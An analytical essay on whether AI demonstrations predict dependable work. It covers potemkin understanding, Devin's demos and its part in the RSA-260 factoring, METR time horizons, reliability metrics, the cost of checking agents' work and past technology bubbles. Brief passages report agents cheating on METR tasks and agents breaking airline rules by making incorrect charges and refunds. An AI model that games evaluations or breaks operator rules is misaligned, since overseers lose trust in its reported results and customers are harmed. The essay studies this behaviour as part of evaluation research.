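Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that an exam can work while covering only a tiny part of a subject because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. A good examiner picks questions that would expose each of them. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone, and any human who answers all of them correctly must have the concept right. If models can misunderstand in ways that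 humans do not, a model may pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong, which they call potemkin understanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had just defined by judging whether an example fitted, producing an example under given constraints, or editing one so that it did or did not fit. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme perfectly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

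The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 did best at production, with 23% failures, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%. The models misjudged about 27.5% of the examples. Mancoridis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.55. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so they doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing.

A second experiment tested whether a model's idea of a concept was wrong or inconsistent. The model produced either an example of the concept or a deliberate non-example, then had to say in a new conversation which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, which means each contradicted itself about three times in ten.

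The weakest part of the study is the comparison with people. The theory requires that humans who can define a concept can also use it, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks. They instead give examples of mistakes that they think no informed person would make. Some are convincing, but plenty of students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and then fail to find one. Some of the answers are also debatable. The psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts could reasonably disagree about which bias a post shows. Even if the gap between models and humans is real, its size is therefore unknown.

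Results for newer models were already mixed in 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering, scored only 0.03 and 0.04 for inconsistency. Working in steps may not fully explain this, since Gemini 2.0 scored 0.09 without it. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, against 35% for GPT-4o. In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered them and graded the answers. There, o3-mini also did worse than GPT-4o. So the step-by-step models had mostly stopped contradicting themselves about their own examples, but had not become reliably better at applying concepts. All of these models are far behind those of late 2026, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. A fluent explanation is still poor evidence that a model can do the job, because its training data includes thousands of explanations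 and may include far fewer worked cases.

### Devin from its launch to a factoring record

The start-up Cognition introduced its coding agent Devin on 12 March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, its chief executive, Scott Wu, wrote that Devin could carry out engineering tasks that needed thousands of decisions, and had even completed real jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork. Short videos showed it building a website, fixing bugs and finishing an Upwork job. In *Anatomy of a Viral Product Video*, sallysliu (2025) counted 15 people whose endorsements Cognition reposted that day. Together they had about three million followers, and only five gave any sign of having tried Devin.

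Cognition also published much better evidence than its videos. It ran Devin on 570 problems, a random quarter of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which systems fix real bugs or add features in open-source software and are graded by running tests on the result. Devin solved 79 of them (13.86%). Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) describes failures as well as successes, including a case in which Devin made the required change for several datasets but missed two others. The best earlier system had solved 1.96% without help, so Devin was a large advance. But it still failed on about six of every seven problems, and its 79 successes were enough for Cognition to make dozens of videos without showing a failure.

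In April Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, examined the Upwork video in a reply called "Debunking Devin", as 80 Level's *First AI software engineer creators are accused of lying* reported. Cognition had invited viewers to watch Devin get paid for its work, but Brown found no evidence in the video that it had been paid. He did the customer's job himself in about half an hour, while the timestamps in Devin's chat ran over many hours and into the next day. Brown uses AI coding tools, and he objected to the hype around Devin rather than to AI.

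Cognition opened Devin to all customers in December 2024. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes a trial at the research company Answer.AI. The first two tasks went well. Devin copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets, guiding its user through the account settings, and built a planet tracker for someone giving instructions from a phone. Encouraged, the team gave it 18 more tasks. Devin succeeded at one and failed at 14, and three were inconclusive.

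Husain and colleagues were experienced users who watched two real successes on their own problems, with no editing or choosing of the best take. They still drew the conclusion that Brooks warns about. They never found a way to predict which tasks would work, and tasks much like the early successes failed. Devin spent more than a day attempting a setup that the hosting service does not allow. It made a colour theme for a web page that looked fine until its user changed a setting and found that the theme did nothing. One team member spent several hours on a feature with Devin, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

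Three successes in 20 tasks is 15%, close to the 13.86% in Cognition's own report. The agreement is partly luck, because the tasks were different, Devin had changed in the meantime, and with so few tasks the true rate could be between about 3% and 38%. Still, a buyer who ignored the videos and read the benchmark result would have expected roughly the right success rate.

Other users got more out of Devin. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, tuliren (April 2025) compared it to having three to five interns per engineer and thought it worth $500 a month, but wrote that such tools fail as soon as a task gets slightly more complex and that an engineer has to finish what Devin starts. Anthropic, which has Cognition as a customer, now lists Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US Army among the organisations where Cognition has deployed its agents, but a list of clients does not show how well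 the agents work.

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, announced that he had factored RSA-260. The number has 260 digits, or 862 bits (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*), and is the product of two large primes. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering such primes from their product, and in 1991 a company that sold the technology published a list of these numbers as a challenge. The previous record, RSA-250, was set in 2020. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on that one, told Scientific American that he would expect RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*).

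When Lu factored RSA-260, Devin agents helped him write and speed up code for graphics chips, tune the settings and organise the computing runs, according to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak summary of Lu's technical account. Lu used a known algorithm and existing open-source software rather than a new mathematical method, and by his estimate cut the cost of the most expensive stage to about a tenth of the best publicly known figure. The calculation used about 4,900 days of graphics-chip time, worth about $414,000, but took about two weeks because many chips ran at once.

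Sixteen days later, an Anthropic researcher factored a larger number, RSA-896, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and idle chips (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). A second success with a different agent makes it less likely that the first was a fluke. Neither record threatens commonly used encryption, which relies on numbers of about 2,000 bits or more.

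One genuine success does prove that a system can do a task at least once, and it is sometimes the first sign of an ability that later becomes dependable. In March 2024 Devin solved one benchmark problem in seven, and thirty months later it did useful work on a record that had stood for six years. People who dismissed it after Brown's video or the Answer.AI trial would have badly underestimated how much it would improve.

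But Cognition chose the task, and it was a favourable one. Lu had already found a factor of another enormous number in 2019. He directed the agents, the algorithm was known, and he could measure every gain in speed. His role fits the second of Brooks's laws well, which is that most successful AI systems have a human somewhere in the loop whose intelligence "smooths the edges". Nobody has published a rerun of the 20 Answer.AI tasks that would show how much Devin has improved at ordinary jobs. Devin is also a selected example, because people go back to the demonstrations that came true. Facebook M drew admiring headlines too, and the company gave it up.

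### When a machine can check the result

Lu announced a 130-digit number that he said divides RSA-260. Anyone with suitable software could do the division and see that he was right. It didn't matter how persuasive he was or how many failed attempts he had left out. Division reveals any false factor, so work of this kind can't pass the check unless it is correct.

In 2026 AI systems produced mathematical proofs that passed a proof checker, a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. A model trained to impress people can't get a proof past the checker by writing confidently. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant, since a valid proof of the wrong theorem is useless. For a famous conjecture, many mathematicians can read the statement, which is much less work than reading the whole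 proof.

Choosing the best of five takes can make a video of a system that succeeds 40% of the time misleading, but the same kind of selection can help users when an automatic checker does the choosing. The system can try five times, discard the failures and deliver a correct answer in 92% of cases, provided the attempts are independent. This is one reason AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming, and why experience there may be a poor guide to work that only people can judge.

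A checker does not show who did the work, however. When Lu posted his factor, anyone could confirm it, but Scientific American reported that he had seemingly used no AI and presumed that he had tested primes at random. Lu later said both guesses were wrong. Finding out what an agent contributed to a verified result requires studying how people produced it. A list of correct proofs also omits the problems a system tried and failed to solve, so a company can exaggerate its success rate without publishing a wrong proof.

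Most software is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a memo. Tests can catch many errors, but they cover only the cases someone thought of. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges wrote three to five tests and approved programs that failed the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem. If a company lets agents write its code, its protection against errors is about as good as its own tests.

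## From a single success to dependable work

Tests matter more the longer an agent works between checks, because small errors add up. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to arrange a business trip and gets each step right 95% of the time. If mistakes are independent and any one of them spoils the trip, the agent succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it succeeds 98% of the time.

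To finish a 20-step task 99% of the time, an agent can fail at no more than about one step in 2,000. For a 200-step task, the limit is about one in 20,000. An afternoon of watching an agent is too short to tell these two failure rates apart.

Real agents can do better than this calculation suggests, since they notice and repair some of their mistakes. They can also do worse if a long task makes each step harder. Still, the calculation explains how an agent can seem competent at every step a buyer checks and yet fail at most jobs.

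### Doing the same task eight times

A company that sells an agent is promising that it will work many times, so buyers need to know how often it succeeds when it repeats a task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this. An agent handles customer-service requests under a company's rules, while another language model plays the customer. A program then checks whether the company's database contains what it should. The measure, pass^k, is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

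Pass^k is easily confused with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (pass@8) but a 0.4% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8). The first number matters to a presenter who can show only the best attempt, but the reliability an airline gets when it puts the agent in charge of refunds is closer to the second.

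In 2024 GPT-4o succeeded at fewer than half of the τ-bench tasks, and its chance of completing the same retail task in all of eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%. Later versions of the test added telecoms, banking and voice calls. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, separates consistency from accuracy by dividing pass^3 by the success rate on a single attempt. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would score 0.81.

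The 43% figure assumes that the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. If it instead always succeeded on 90% of tasks and always failed on the rest, pass^8 would be 90%. Most buyers would much prefer that agent, because they could learn which tasks not to give it.

Actual agents fall between these extremes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, normally runs an agent six times on each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have produced six identical results. Much of the failure that looks random in an average success rate therefore comes from tasks that the agent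 can't do at all, and trying again won't help with those.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, programs score most of the work, and staff look for runs in which an agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

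S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

S(t) is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) uses the same curve to derive the horizon for any other success rate p, as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1.

Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work for two hours.

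The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By March 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take that figure literally, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

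METR was running out of hard tasks. After it enlarged its collection to 228, only 31 took a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those; the times for the rest were estimates. On 20 November METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

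The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In late November the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the times people take to complete the tasks as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal variation between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error alone could mean that a 40-hour horizon is really 17 hours or 92.

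A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from two minutes to 30. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones.

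Buyers have another reason for caution, which is that METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can usually be scored by a program. The human times are those of somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a regular employee would often be quicker. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running a test on it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

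### A half-life for agents

A 50% success rate is too low for most unattended work, so buyers would like to know the 99% horizon. METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple way to calculate it. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. Survival analysts call this chance the hazard. If the hazard is λ, the probability of getting through a task of length t is e^(−λt). At the 50% horizon, T, this probability is one half, so λ = ln 2/T, and

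S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and T is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

The longest task that an agent can finish with probability p is T × log₂(1/p), where T is the agent's half-life. The 80% horizon is about 0.32T, the 90% horizon 0.15T and the 99% horizon 0.014T. An agent with a half-life of 40 hours would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 35 minutes or less.

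Engineers count high success rates in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI work on self-driving cars, argued in an October 2025 interview that each further nine takes about as much effort as the one before. Ord's model implies something similar about time. Above 90%, each extra nine divides the horizon by about ten, which takes 3.3 doublings to make up. That is about two years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about one year at the recent pace of 3.6 months.

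Ord's formula fitted the early data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, where the formula predicts 0.32. The fit was worse for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of two hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). A constant hazard would have given an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

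In January Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull, S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k). When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so most failures come early. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this in February. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that agents do better than the constant-hazard model suggests on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

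A buyer would want to leave an agent unattended on the shorter tasks. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The β of 0.8 is roughly what GPT-5's two horizons imply, and the k of 0.6 is typical of Hamilton's estimates.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| METR's curve, β = 0.8 | 7 hours | 8 minutes |
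| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes |

We cannot tell from the data which of the last two rows to believe. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted seven models better and METR's curve fitted seven others better. Ord compared the same two kinds of curve, found that their 99% horizons differed by a factor of 20, compared with a factor of four here, and called such horizons "deeply uncertain". The values of β and k also come from models older than GPT-6 Astra. But on all three curves, an agent that can finish a week's work half the time is dependable only on jobs that would take a person minutes.

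### Has reliability kept up with accuracy?

A time horizon also doesn't measure whether an agent copes with a reworded instruction or how much damage it does when it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure these things separately from accuracy, using four dimensions of reliability taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

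| Dimension | Meaning | How the Princeton group tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets similar results in similar ways at similar cost | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Small changes do not upset it | Five rewordings of each instruction, tools that failed 20% of the time, changed data formats |
| Predictability | Its confidence matches its success | Asking it how confident it was after each task |
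| Safety | It rarely breaks rules, and does little harm when it does | A language model looked for violations and graded their severity |

They divided these into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on work that involves browsing the web and using files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them.

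Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Overall reliability, an average of the first three dimensions, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models estimated their overall success rates more accurately and broke fewer rules, although incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. On GAIA, they were not noticeably better at identifying their own wrong answers. Many still made mistakes when someone reworded an instruction, and models that could solve a task often failed to do it every time. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because larger models can approach a problem in more ways.

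Part of this result comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time is therefore rated less consistent, even though it has become more useful. This happens because the researchers wanted metrics that did not depend on accuracy. Their study is good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically make an agent consistent, but weaker evidence about how many failures a buyer would see, because failures can fall a long way while the reliability score barely changes.

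They also used a single set-up for each test, and 26 airline tasks are very few. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

### Can agents repair their mistakes?

The strict calculation for 20 steps assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. If an agent makes a mistake at 5% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.5% of steps stay wrong. The agent then finishes the task 90% of the time instead of 36%.

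An outside checker can have the same effect. If a test after each step catches every mistake and the agent gets one retry, the agent fails only when it gets the same step wrong twice, so it finishes all 20 steps 95% of the time. But if the test catches only half of the mistakes, the agent finishes without an error about 60% of the time, even with unlimited retries.

Agents must already be avoiding or repairing most of their mistakes. With a 95% success rate per step and no repairs, an agent would finish a 200-step task about once in 30,000 attempts, and a week of programming surely takes more than 200 steps. The Princeton experiments offer more direct evidence. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail or return errors, most models did nearly as well as before, so they could usually recover from a failure that was easy to detect, but a wrong assumption early in a task produces no error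 message.

People may still be better at this. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, and Hamilton interpreted people's low k the same way. Hamilton also saw the falling hazard of AI models as a sign that the models overcome problems as they work.

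But a curve like this can appear even if an agent never corrects its mistakes. Suppose such an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. It will succeed at 41% of all four-hour tasks and 29% of all eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard would have predicted 17% for the eight-hour tasks (0.41²). The agent seems to become more reliable as it goes on because nearly all of its successes at eight hours come from the easier half.

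Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever β is 1 or less, METR's curve could come from tasks with a constant or even rising hazard. Measuring the same curve more precisely would not show how the hazard changes within a task.

Repeated runs can help because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. When Zhao added this information, the results for nine of the ten strongest models in METR's newer data pointed to a rising hazard, as one would expect if errors compound. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, the results were unclear for all ten. The interpretation also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task.

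Zhao tested that last assumption on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model had to calculate a chain of numbers, multiplying the previous result by one listed number and adding another. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. In 800 runs of each version, the model got all 24 shared steps right 87% of the time in the short version and 72% in the long one. Three further experiments gave similar results. In one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the same 48 steps when the task continued to 96.

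Longer lists of numbers in the instructions were the largest cause, and accounted for most of the effect in the first model and about half in the second. So the steps were not independent, but here the dependence made long tasks harder than the simple calculation predicts. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining 24 steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about its level on short tasks.

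That last result supports breaking long jobs into pieces. A company that can verify an agent's work at the halfway point can turn one unreliable long task into two more reliable short ones. But it needs a correct intermediate result, and for a market analysis or a contract negotiation there may be no easy way to get one. Zhao's models were small and did arithmetic without tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for the agents that companies now sell.

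### The buyer's sum

An agent can be worth buying long before it is dependable, if somebody checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why so many programmers use AI assistants that still make mistakes. But checking costs money. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability and the checking it requires.

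Suppose a person does a job for $100. An agent does it for $5, and checking the result costs $30. If the checker catches every failure and a person then redoes the job, the expected cost is

$5 + $30 + (1 − p) × $100

where p is the agent's success rate. This comes to $85 at 50% success and $45 at 90%. Now suppose one failure in ten slips past the checker and costs $1,000 in refunds, repairs or lost customers. An average failure then costs 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000, or $190, and the totals rise to $130 and $54. A buyer who doesn't check at all pays $5 for each run and $1,000 for each failure.

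| Success rate | Every failure caught | One failure in ten missed | No checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $85 | $130 | $505 |
| 90% | $45 | $54 | $105 |
| 99% | $36 | $37 | $15 |
| 99.9% | $35 | $35 | $6 |

With perfect checking, the agent is cheaper than the person once it succeeds more than 35% of the time. If the checker misses one failure in ten, the agent has to succeed 66% of the time, and with no checking, just over 90%. Until the success rate reaches about 96%, the buyer still has to pay a checker for every job, so further improvements in the agent save less and less. Above that rate, checking costs more than it saves, so the buyer can stop checking and costs fall sharply.

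It may be optimistic to assume that reviewers miss only one failure in ten. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges approved about half of the wrong programs. If half of the failures slip through, an agent with a 90% success rate costs $90 per job, which hardly justifies setting it up. But the calculation assumes that a person doing the job never makes a mistake. If people made a $1,000 mistake in 5% of jobs, their work would cost $150 per job, and the agent could fail more often and still save money.

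Costs are much lower when a machine can check the work. Suppose an automatic test costs $1 and catches every failure. An agent that succeeds half the time and keeps trying until it passes needs two attempts on average, for a total of $12. This assumes that the agent has a 50% chance on every task, which METR's results for GPT-5 contradict. If the agent always succeeds at a third of the tasks, never succeeds at another third and succeeds half the time at the rest, a sensible buyer might allow three attempts before calling in a person. The average cost is then $49, compared with $85 when a person checks every result.

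The same calculation limits what sellers can charge. At 50% success with perfect checking, the buyer saves $15 per job, so a seller who raises the price of a run from $5 to more than $20 will lose the customer. At 99% with no checking, the buyer saves $85, and the seller could charge up to $90. Much of the income that sellers hope to earn from unattended agents therefore depends on raising the success rate from 90% to 99%. A buyer can't see that difference in a demonstration, and METR doesn't yet measure it.

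## How demonstrations turn into investment

The second premise of the bubble argument is that investors, like buyers, form their expectations from demonstrations. Buyers who distrust a demonstration can run a trial, but most investors have to decide on a price without one.

### Four conditions for a technology bubble

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch ask why some inventions set off a bubble in shares while equally important ones do not. They studied 58 innovations from 1850 to 1970, then tested their answer on 30 more recent ones. A bubble is more likely when nobody yet knows how companies will make money from the invention, or which of them will, and when a simple story about it spreads through the press. It is also more likely when investors can buy "pure plays", companies whose fortunes depend on that one technology, and when many of the buyers are new to investing.

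Radio met all four conditions in the 1920s. Anyone could hear that it worked, but nobody knew whether the profits would come from broadcasting, selling sets or making transmitters. A share in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932.

On this account, a public demonstration matters because it gives thousands of people the same story at once, but they also need a market where they can act on it. In April 1879 Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with twelve electric arc lamps that people could see for miles. Local businessmen financed his company privately and mostly kept their shares, so Cleveland had no bubble. In London, small investors could easily buy shares in companies with rights to the same system, and had two weeks to pay. Investors put about £7 million into British electrical companies in the first five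 months of 1882. In May the main Brush company lost £600,000 of its value in three days.

A demonstration can also fail to attract investment. Alexander Graham Bell showed his telephone in 1876, but three years later his company could get only $50 each for shares with a face value of $100, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch. The telegraph company Western Union then settled its legal dispute with Bell and agreed to stay out of telephones. Within months of getting only $50, Bell's company sold the last of the shares for $600 each.

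The theory is partly circular, because Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if it involved inexperienced investors and a recognisable story. They avoid this problem when they compare inventions that had a boom and bust with inventions that didn't.

AI meets the conditions about as well as radio did. Goldfarb scored AI at eight out of eight when the journalist Brian Merchant asked him to apply the framework for *Wired* in October 2025. Anthropic's share sale has since given the public another pure play to invest in. A high score means a bubble could easily form, but it doesn't measure how far prices exceed fundamental value.

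### The Lindbergh boom

In May 1927 Charles Lindbergh flew alone from New York to Paris in 33 and a half hours. Goldfarb and Kirsch count 127 share flotations by airlines and aircraft companies in the wave that followed. Shares in the aircraft maker Curtiss cost $17 in 1925, $34 at the time of the flight and $125 in June 1928, according to *From Soaring Dreams to Crashing Reality* on The Bubble Blog.

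By those figures, the price had already doubled before Lindbergh landed. Parks (2013), in *Flying high before the (stock market) crash*, gives two other causes of the aviation boom. The whole stock market was soaring, and the cheap aircraft left over from the First World War were wearing out, so manufacturers could sell new ones. Lindbergh's flight probably steered a lot of money into aviation, but much of it came from investors who were already looking for something to buy.

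Lindbergh's flight was a real achievement but weak evidence about air travel. Six men had died in the previous eight months preparing or attempting the same crossing. His plane carried one person and a great deal of fuel, and Pan American did not begin regular transatlantic passenger flights by aeroplane until 1939. Within the United States, the number of airline passengers rose from about 6,000 in 1926 to 173,000 in 1929. Investors were right that flying would grow quickly, but the transatlantic service that Lindbergh's flight seemed to promise was twelve years away, and investors waiting for it would have gone through the crash of 1929. Nearly all shares fell in that crash, so we can't tell how far aviation shares would have fallen on their own.

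### Promises that become requirements

A demonstration can lead investors to spend money even if they doubt it. Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, explained how this works in his 1993 thesis *Promising Technology*. Engineers promise a result to win support. If enough sponsors and rivals accept the promise, it becomes a target, and even people who doubted it have to meet it or explain why they haven't. Van Lente and Arie Rip later gave the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's 1965 forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip makers then planned their research around the forecast because each expected its competitors to meet it.

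*The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente, 2006) brought this research together. It describes expectations as "performative", meaning that a forecast attracts people and money that help make it true. It also discusses the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's "certainty trough". The people who build a technology know its faults and tend to be less sure of it than managers and sponsors, who are committed to it but too far from the work to see those faults. Most investors in agents are in the same position as the managers and sponsors.

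If van Lente is right, a cloud company might build data centres mainly because its rivals are building them. An embarrassing failure by an agent would then have little effect on the company's plans, but they could change a lot if a rival stopped building.

### Expert systems in the 1980s

An expert system is a program that applies hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which programmers write after interviewing specialists. MYCIN, from Stanford University, recommended drugs for serious infections. In a 1979 test, outside specialists judged prescriptions without knowing which came from the program. They approved 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions and between 42.5% and 62.5% of those from each of five Stanford medical faculty members. Even so, hospitals never used MYCIN to treat patients.

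Companies had more success with narrower jobs. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used a system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that by 1986 XCON was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. They say the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

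Governments behaved much as van Lente would expect. Japan began its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982, promising computers that could reason and converse. Before Japan had built these machines, Britain responded with a £350 million programme, and the US military with one that cost about $1 billion over ten years.

The bust started in 1987 with companies such as Symbolics, which made expensive computers designed for AI programs. Ordinary workstations had become good enough to run the same software for much less, and a market worth about half a billion dollars collapsed. Expert systems themselves also failed on cases their rules did not cover, and specialists had to keep rewriting the rules as products and procedures changed.

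The customers mostly did better than the sellers. The chemical company DuPont used about 100 small expert systems, which saved it an estimated $10 million a year, and banks and insurers still use software built on similar rules. XCON became useful within a few years because its task was narrow. Hand-written rules never produced the broader competence that seemed likely after MYCIN's test. Programs that could discuss almost any medical case came some forty years later and used a different method, in which the investors of the 1980s had no stake.

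### Self-driving cars

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of about 2,850 miles. The researchers worked the accelerator and brake throughout. Ten years later Stanford's car Stanley won a US military contest by driving 132 miles through the desert with no one inside. Google hired several veterans of such contests, and in March 2012 it released a video of a blind man riding to a drive-through restaurant in one of its self-driving cars. That September its co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have the technology within five years.

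Carmakers then invested heavily in self-driving start-ups. General Motors bought Cruise in 2016, in a deal that newspapers valued at up to $1 billion, and Ford promised $1 billion to Argo AI in 2017. Max Chafkin, writing in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in October 2022, put the industry's total spending at about $100 billion.

By then many companies had given up. Zoox, which investors had valued at $3.2 billion in 2018, sold itself to Amazon in 2020, reportedly for about $1.2 billion. That December, Uber handed over its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Argo closed in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

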